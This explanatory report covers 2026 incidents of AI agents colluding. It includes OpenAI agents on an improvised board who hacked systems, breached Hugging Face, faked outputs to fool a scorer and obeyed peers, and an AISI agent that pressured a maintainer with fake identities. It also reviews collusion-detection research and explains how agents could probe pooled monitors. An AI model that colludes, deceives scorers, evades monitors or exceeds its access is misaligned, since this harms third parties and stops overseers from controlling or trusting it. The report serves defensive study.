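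OpenAI had never set up the scorer that the agents expected to read their transcripts, so they could simply have submitted the flags. They had taken the idea of such a scorer from the published paper about the test, and hundreds of them acted on it, much as the crew of *Vincennes* acted on a false report of an F-14.

The agents also faced the fleet's problem of duplicated work. One coordinating agent noted "too many duplicate efforts" in its reasoning and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others claimed jobs, asked each other to hold off, and posted vetoes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. These rules did not work consistently. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, received no answer and went ahead. METR believes the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent probably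 could not have, but it could not tell how much the coordination helped overall.

### Who noticed, and when

Agents at OpenAI had been leaving each other notes since 12 May, when one in a training run asked for a missing file. Staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the attack:

- On 26 May or thereabouts, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
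- On 27 June, a security tool detected agents probing the network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and found the board, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the software store, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it.

OpenAI then blocked the route to administrator access and replaced the store, which erased the messages. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board.

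OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or its significance in early July. This supports pooling what people notice as well as what AI monitors detect. But pooling might not have been enough, because the responders in June knew about the board and the run still continued.

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. By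 then, each company had held part of the evidence for a week.

### Accounts left for other agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced AI models can do. In late July, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in simulated networks. The agents had to, for example, find a protected piece of data. They had open internet access so that they could download tools.

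AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across ten runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

One agent also posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It left behind accounts and files with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them.

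The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort, so the case provides less evidence about groups than OpenAI's does. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and plans an independent review with METR.

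### Which safeguards were running

Anderson writes that OpenAI deliberately disabled monitoring in these evaluations and used models with reduced refusals. OpenAI's report specifies that the company had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, but that a general security tool was running. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it used them mainly for internal coding rather than research tests. AISI had also disabled the classifiers, and its security monitoring was not designed to follow an evaluation as it ran.

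Neither incident therefore tests pooled monitoring, and separate monitoring might have been enough. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The company also estimates that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI produced both results itself, already knowing what had happened, but they are plausible because many of the actions were plainly wrong by themselves, unlike the small tasks in the GTG-1002 campaign.

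Pooling might have helped more with reviewing alerts. If each of the 700 attacking agents had raised a single alert, two reviewers who can together investigate thirty alerts a day would have needed more than three weeks. Grouping the alerts by the board all the agents used would have turned them into one case.

The investigation has limits too. METR looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact the report. Most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board, so they contain little evidence about agents that did not use it. The researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

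Agents also faked command outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use a different record.

### Copying, a shared environment or training

Agents may have joined the attack because they copied their peers. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. But agents also learned from the board that the attack was possible, which could have drawn in an agent with no interest in its peers. METR had a model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining, allowing more than one reason per agent. The model classified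 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group.

Another explanation is that the agents acted alike because they were all in the same environment. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents also had the same ideas independently. For example, the agent that started the main board didn't know that others had begun using a different one about five hours earlier.

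Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives further examples of agents acting alike. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a pricing game, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without a direct channel still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

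Training may also have made the agents too willing to work for others. OpenAI trains models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to improvised channels. In rare cases during training, agents earned rewards for using such channels. The internal research model had also trained while the earlier board existed. Anderson describes the result as deference to other agents, and some of the agents' reasoning fits that description. One agent wrote "We should obey collective" after it had promised to risk its own task for a group experiment.

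All three explanations could be partly right. Impossible tasks may have led agents to the board, training may have made them respond to requests, and the example of others may have drawn them into the attack. Controlled experiments could separate these effects by changing one condition at a time.

| Change to the test | If copying is the main cause | If the environment is the main cause | If training is the main cause |
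|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every channel between agents | Far fewer attack | About as many attack | Far fewer attack |
| Keep the board, but make every task solvable | Many still join | Far fewer join | Many still join |
| Use a model not trained to work with other agents | Many still join | Many still join | Far fewer join |

The experimenters should also choose at random which agents get access to the board. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to persuade. The 90% figure may therefore be much too high for ordinary agents. Varying what the board contains would also help. If copying matters, agents should refuse more often when they see peers refusing.

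Nobody outside OpenAI can run these experiments on the model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI says it has withdrawn the model from its own researchers too. Comparisons between companies might help. Anderson notes that Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission. If we knew whether Anthropic uses similar training, Anderson says, we could see how readily the behaviour emerges under different methods.

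Research on how behaviour spreads between agents is at an early stage. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that it is currently easy to stop bad ideas from spreading between agents. However, Anderson suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate. Weckbecker and colleagues studied spread through hidden associations in text, which Anderson expects to be much harder to filter.

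Filtering messages between agents would help a company if the agents copied cheating from each other, but would do little if impossible tasks led each agent to cheat separately.

### A channel for warnings and for invitations

Ships using the Cooperative Engagement Capability can share data freely because their crews all want to stop the same missiles. AI agents may not share their company's aims as reliably. If the twenty coding agents had a channel for warning each other about a malicious software package, they could also use it to share a way around a permission check.

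Agents occasionally used the board at OpenAI to restrain each other. One agent considered using a hacked system to email the owner of a private dataset, and asked the others for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did, and it found only one clear case of an agent refusing to take part in the attack.

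A company can't count on keeping agents apart by closing one channel. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their board within two days of losing it, and they communicated in several other places too. It may be more useful to make sure monitors can read whatever channels the agents use. But a monitor that is itself a language model could then be swayed by the messages too, which is another reason to follow Anderson's advice and use a different family of models for the monitor.

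### Who may read the pool

A navy would not let an enemy see its fleet's shared picture, because the enemy would learn which of its missiles the ships had failed to detect. Agents that can read the monitors' pooled alerts gain the same advantage, because they can work out which actions have raised none.

A group can exploit this better than a single agent. At OpenAI, agents persuaded others with little time left to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks, so that the rest could learn about the scorer. A similar group could test the monitors. Suppose there are ten ways to steal a file, and the monitors have an independent 80% chance of catching each one. An agent that picks one method blindly has a 20% chance of escaping notice. If ten agents each try a different method on an unimportant file and then read the pool, they have an 89% chance of finding at least one method that raised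 no alert. Their trials would raise eight alerts on average, so the company could still stop them if reviewers acted quickly.

A rule about who may read the pool isn't enough to keep it secret, because agents may obtain credentials that get around the rule. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's systems obtained credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. During the earlier attack, agents had also obtained working access tokens for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, where staff might discuss an intrusion. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the credentials or the tokens to follow an investigation, but a company should plan for that possibility.

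The defenders' response also reveals information to the agents. Some agents noticed on 13 July that their stolen credentials no longer worked, and one told the board. If a company stops suspicious agents one at a time, the rest may learn from each stoppage. If the company can tell which agents belong to the group, it would do better to pause them all at once.

If agents are kept out of the pool, honest ones miss warnings that would help them. The company could send agents selected warnings through a separate, signed channel. A warning such as "Do not install this package" is enough to protect an agent without telling it which monitor raised the alarm or why.

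### Agents that report on each other

Agents may notice misconduct before any monitor does. Dozens of them knew about OpenAI's new board within hours, more than two days before the main attack. But METR found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only three to six that considered it, among about 1,300 transcripts. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to reach anyone. Others treated the board as the authority. One agent that found a private key in the logs called for urgent containment, but addressed the call to the other agents.

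Even a small willingness to report could be valuable in a large group. If each of the 1,200 agents had decided independently, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the board, the chance of at least one report would have been 70%. Copies of one model are unlikely to decide independently, though, so the true chance may have been much lower.

Some evidence suggests that agents will ask people for help. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions for the same software, without telling them about each other. They often sabotaged one another, but some later apologised, agreed a truce and asked for a human to intervene. But these agents had an obvious reason to want help, whereas the agents on OpenAI's board benefited from the cheating they would have had to report.

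Reports should go to a monitor or a person rather than to other agents. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that pointed to the right one was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. One agent's warning could be lost in the same way if the group had to approve it first.

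The best arrangement is probably a reporting line that agents can write to but not read. This keeps most of the value of their reports without revealing what the monitors know. Because an agent can lie about its peers, the company should treat a report only as a reason to check the records. It should also tell every agent that the line exists and that using it is part of the job, which would remove two of the reasons OpenAI's agents gave for staying silent. To test whether agents will use the line, the company could send them a message in which a supposed peer proposes breaking a rule, and count how many report it.

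## Finding collusion by comparing agents: experiments of 2026

The agents at OpenAI discussed their plans on a board that anyone who found it could read. Agents that collude less openly may each leave a record that looks ordinary, in which case the evidence is in how they treat each other. Monitoring each agent separately can't find that evidence, because each monitor sees only one side of the relationship.

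Suppose the company's twenty coding agents review each other's work. Each reviews ten changes by each of the other nineteen, and honest reviewers approve 70% of changes. Agents 3 and 8 approve all of each other's changes but review everyone else's honestly. Agent 3's overall approval rate is then about 72%, which would not stand out to a monitor that watches only agent 3. But the chance that a given pair of honest agents would approve all twenty of each other's changes is 0.7^20, or about 1 in 1,250.

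Comparing agents also creates more opportunities for coincidence. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so there is about a 14% chance that at least one honest pair looks like this. They also form over a million groups of two or more. And agents 3 and 8 may have a good reason to approve each other's changes, such as working on the same part of the code.

Four studies from 2026 tested ways to detect collusion in groups of language models. One used the agents' actions and messages, and three relied mainly on the models' internal activity.

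### Measuring what a coalition gains

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured collusion by what the colluding agents gain at the others' expense. It used cooperative tasks with a known scoring formula, such as dividing up software tickets, scheduling meetings and moving patients through hospitals. In the ticket task, a team of agents discusses who should do what, then each agent claims one ticket.

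The measure is based on regret, the number of extra points an agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the coalition's. If the coalition's members could each have earned one extra point, and the others could have earned four on average, the advantage is three.

Nakamura and colleagues tested nineteen models. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without hinting that the agents should misuse it, and compared the results with those from the same tasks with only a public channel. A language model also rated the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

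The private channel changed what agents wrote more reliably than what they did. The collusion rating rose by 0.51 points on average (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage rose in eleven of the nineteen models, but about half would show a rise by chance alone. The average rise was 0.31 (interval −0.52 to 1.19), so there may have been no effect. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed a clear gain over fifty repetitions, but Nakamura and colleagues chose it for the longer test because it had already shown a large gain. When they instructed the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in fifteen models.

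Some of the "collusion" in the messages may be ordinary, desirable teamwork. In one example from the condition without instructions, an agent claims a ticket and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work.

The same problem affects a countermeasure that worked well in the study. A monitor read the private channel and posted its findings on the public one, which cut the advantage of agents instructed to collude from 3.8 to 0.4. But the monitor's instructions were to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, whether or not it affects anyone else, so it would also flag two honest agents dividing up their work.

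Regret is useful for research because it directly measures harm to the group. A company would find it harder to use, since a software project has no formula for the best possible division of work. Calculating regret also requires knowing in advance which agents belong to the coalition.

### When the written record shows too little

Agents may not write down enough for a monitor to judge their intentions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the institute's pre-release tests of new models. In the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

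凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives figures from the report. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and did so without writing down any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

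In another test, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the version tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

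These tests measure what models can do when instructed, and the report doesn't estimate how often they do it in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful. But if an agent can work out its part in a plan without writing it down, pooling the transcripts of all the agents involved may not reveal the plan.

### Combining readings from inside the models

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) examined the models' internal activity instead. As a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They trained a probe to distinguish colluding agents' activations from honest agents' activations, used it to score each agent, and then combined the scores for the group.

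Rose and colleagues trained the probe on committees of four agents that discuss a question and vote between two options. In half of the runs, two members had private instructions to push through the worse option and a private channel for planning. Without retraining the probe, the researchers then applied it to workplace tasks, such as code review and news writing, in which agents have different roles, and to a card game in which one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk.

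The experiments compared five ways of combining the readings. Taking the highest score works best when one agent stands out. Subtracting the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest suits a colluding pair, but it assumes that exactly two of the four agents collude. Another method ignores the probe and measures how similar all the agents' activations are. No method was best in every case, which fits the theory, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly each one shows it, and the monitor doesn't know either.

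The study measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With the best method for each of four openly available models, the AUROC was 1.00 on the committees, 0.99–1.00 on the card game and 0.72–0.93 on the workplace tasks. For comparison, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 collusion runs from the card-game transcripts, even after seeing examples from the committees.

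Collusion was harder to detect in larger groups. When Rose and colleagues doubled the number of agents in the workplace tasks to eight but kept two colluders, the best AUROC for one model fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

### A good score and mostly false alarms

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, but a company also needs to know how many of its alerts are real. In the workplace tasks, one method had an AUROC of 0.92 with a Llama model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest runs, it caught 38% of the collusion runs, and no other method caught more at that threshold.

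Suppose a company uses this detector on 10,000 runs, and agents collude in 1 in 1,000 of them. The detector catches about four of the ten collusion runs. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 other runs, so only about 4% of its alerts are real. If agents colluded in 1 in 10 runs, about 81% of its alerts would be real, even though its AUROC would be the same.

The 1% setting is uncertain. The workplace tests included only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would put the false-alarm rate at almost 3%. Researchers need thousands of honest runs to measure a 1% rate properly.

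A monitor can reduce false alarms by gathering evidence over several rounds before it decides. But if it applies an ordinary threshold after every round, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Rose and colleagues describe a way to avoid this but leave testing it to later work. The monitor starts with a total of 1 and, after each round, multiplies it by a number that reflects that round's evidence. If that number averages no more than 1 when nobody is colluding, the chance that an honest group's total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however many times the monitor checks. If the alarm is set at 100 and collusion triples the total each round, the alarm comes after five rounds.

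### Concepts that only two agents share

A probe needs labelled examples of collusion, which exist only for tactics that someone has anticipated. Nobody anticipated the message board at OpenAI. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, therefore developed a detector that needs no labelled examples and compares what different agents appear to be thinking about.

They used a method that translates a model's activations into a list of words the model is disposed to say at that moment, whether or not it says them. They first applied it to DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same kind of committee, just before each agent replied. The list included a word related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse for 86 of 100 colluders, and for 33 agents given honest instructions.

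Comparing agents separated collusion runs from honest runs more clearly. In 35 of 50 collusion runs (70%), the colluding pair had in common at least one of these concepts that neither of the other two agents had. Any pair did so in only 4 of 50 honest runs (8%). These figures may somewhat overstate the separation, because Molinari and Bettineschi chose the words from those unusually common in the colluders' own lists.

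An experiment with the card game suggests that models use these concepts rather than merely contain them. Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the internal signals for "negative" and "hot" (a low and a high count) in the agent receiving the signal. The agent then misread 57% of negative hands as hot, up from 2%. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect.

Their detector doesn't need a list of suspicious words. For each concept, it calculates how large a share of each agent's internal activity the concept accounts for. If the shares for two agents are *a* and *b*, the strength of the link between them is √(*ab*). The detector then subtracts the average strength of their links to outsiders:

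contrast = link within the pair − average link between the pair and outsiders

Suppose a concept accounts for 9% of one agent's activity, 16% of a second agent's, and 1% of each of two other agents'. The link between the first two is √(0.09 × 0.16) = 0.12. The first agent's link to each of the other two is 0.03 and the second agent's is 0.04, for an average of 0.035. Subtracting this average from 0.12 gives a contrast of 0.085. If all four agents had the same share, the contrast would be zero. The detector discards negative contrasts, averages the rest over concepts and rounds of discussion, and gives the group the score of its highest-scoring pair.

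The table gives the average AUROC for four models, compared with the probe that Rose and colleagues trained on labelled examples.

| Setting | Comparing pairs, without examples | Probe trained on examples |
|---|---|---|
| Committees | 0.921 | 0.993 |
| Card game | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Workplace tasks with different roles | 0.519 | 0.729 |

The pair method fails in the workplace tasks because it assumes that honest agents are interchangeable. A developer and a reviewer working on the same change will share concepts that a third agent doesn't, even if both are honest. The detector also had only one observation of each agent in those tasks, but that was enough for an AUROC of 0.78 on the committees, so the different roles probably explain most of the drop.

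The twenty coding agents would cause the same difficulty, since two that work on the payment system have a lot in common. The company could compare those two only with other pairs that share a part of the code, but it might not have enough such pairs.

The method also has trouble identifying the culprits in a group of four. If agents A and B collude, the detector compares them with C and D, and C and D with them. Both comparisons subtract the same links, so a high score shows how the group is divided but not which side is colluding. The detector found the right division in 99% of the committee runs it flagged, but a reviewer still has to examine all four agents.

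### Agents that received the instruction and refused

In these experiments, every colluding agent had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the instructions, even if it learned nothing about what the agent decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) by adding agents that received the same instructions and refused. They ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, mostly with the model Qwen3-14B.

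A probe trained in the same way as Rose and colleagues' could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It treated nearly everyone with private instructions as suspicious:

| Type of agent | Share that the rebuilt detector flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluded | 88% |
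| Received the instruction to collude and refused | 85% |
| Coordinated privately for an honest reason | 76% |
| Had no private instructions | 19% |

A probe trained with refusers and honest coordinators among its examples caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote, with 1% false alarms. But each refuser's prompt included a sentence saying that the agent had declined, and the probe could have relied on that. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages from the record and had the probe score the same replies again, its AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe had also flagged 59% of runs in which the agents received the instruction but never acted on it.

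The shared concepts that Molinari and Bettineschi found could have the same explanation. Their colluding pairs had read similar secret instructions and talked in private, while the comparison agents had done neither. Adding pairs that received the instructions but refused to follow them would show how much of the 70% reflects a decision to collude.

A detector that recognises instructions can still be useful. If an attacker slips a message into an agent's input asking it to help steal data, the company wants to know even if the agent refuses. The alert would wrongly flag the agent as colluding, but the attack would be real, so the company should look for the source of the message before it shuts the agent down.

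Mohsin and Rahman also tried to detect the decision to collude. They gave agents identical instructions that left the choice to them, and trained a probe to separate those that colluded from those that refused. With the instructions removed, the probe could still distinguish the two groups to some extent (AUROC 0.73). Its best version caught 45% of collusion attempts with a 1% false alarm rate. If agents colluded in 1 in 1,000 runs, that would mean about 22 false alarms for each correct one. More training examples did not help.

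The timing of a test can inflate results too. A rule that flags any group in which someone voted for the worse option had an AUROC of 0.99, but it can't be used before the vote, when the company could still prevent the harm. Reading the public discussion helped little at that stage, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the worse option in public. Even a detector given every agent's stated position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

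### Honest coordination

Rose and colleagues count agents as colluding if they have communicated, directly or through others, and all take a harmful action. Ideally they would also require that the communication caused the action, but testing this means rerunning the same events without the messages. Agents that coordinate honestly also communicate, but they don't all take a harmful action. A detector that recognises private planning therefore needs information about harm to distinguish collusion from honest coordination.

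The probe trained on agents' own choices produced its worst false alarms on honest coordinators, apparently because it had learned to detect private agreement more than an intention to deceive. A company whose agents divide up tasks among themselves, as Carlini's compiler-writing agents did, would probably get many such false alarms.

The company could use such a detector to choose which agents to examine, then check what those agents did. Suppose a detector flags agents 3 and 8. If the reviewer finds in the records that they agreed to work on different files, the reviewer can close the case. If the reviewer finds that agent 8 approved a change by agent 3 that removed a permission check, that is evidence of harm that doesn't depend on the detector. The company could also have agents register their partnerships in advance, so that undeclared ones stand out. An honest agent might forget to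 register, so the company should ask about a missing entry rather than punish the agent for it.

### Staged and spontaneous collusion

The detectors did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues tested their probe on pairs of agents that had to accept or reject each other's work. A software fault kept the agents from sending each other enough information to check the work, but they sometimes accepted it anyway. Three of the five methods were no better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73.

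By the study's count, at least one agent colluded in 229 of the 480 rounds, but the agents put collusive reasoning into words in only two of those. Rose and colleagues aren't sure whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement, so a negative result from a probe trained to recognise deliberate deception may have been correct in some of these rounds.

Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to published examples of spontaneous collusion and got an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. A simple classifier that counted words reached 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly. Probes of a model's internals can therefore miss collusion that ordinary text monitoring would catch.

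In another experiment, Mohsin and Rahman trained a model on colluders' replies until it pushed for the worse option without being told to, which is closer to a goal that an agent might acquire in training. The probe ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), but at the alarm threshold from the earlier tests it flagged 21–28% of honest runs as well as every collusion run. The probe trained on agents' choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusion runs. A company would need to reset its thresholds using its own honest runs, and it may not know for certain which runs are honest.

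### Who has access to the activations

These internal methods need the activations of every agent in the group. Developers can read the activations of their own models, as can outside evaluators to whom they give access and companies that run openly available models on their own computers. Companies that rent their models usually can't, but the developer could run the detector for them and send them a score, which they would have to trust.

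Collusion is harder still to detect in groups that use models from several developers. No single developer can read all the activations, and Molinari and Bettineschi's method can only compare agents that run on the same model, because different models represent concepts differently. Even for the message board at OpenAI, where most of the agents ran on the same internal model, only OpenAI could have tested such a detector.

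A company without access to activations can still compare its agents' behaviour using its own records, such as who approves whose changes. The comparison needs a lot of data. If agents 3 and 8 had each reviewed only three of the other's changes instead of ten, an honest pair would have a 12% chance of approving all six. About 22 of the 190 pairs would then look just as suspicious as the colluding one.
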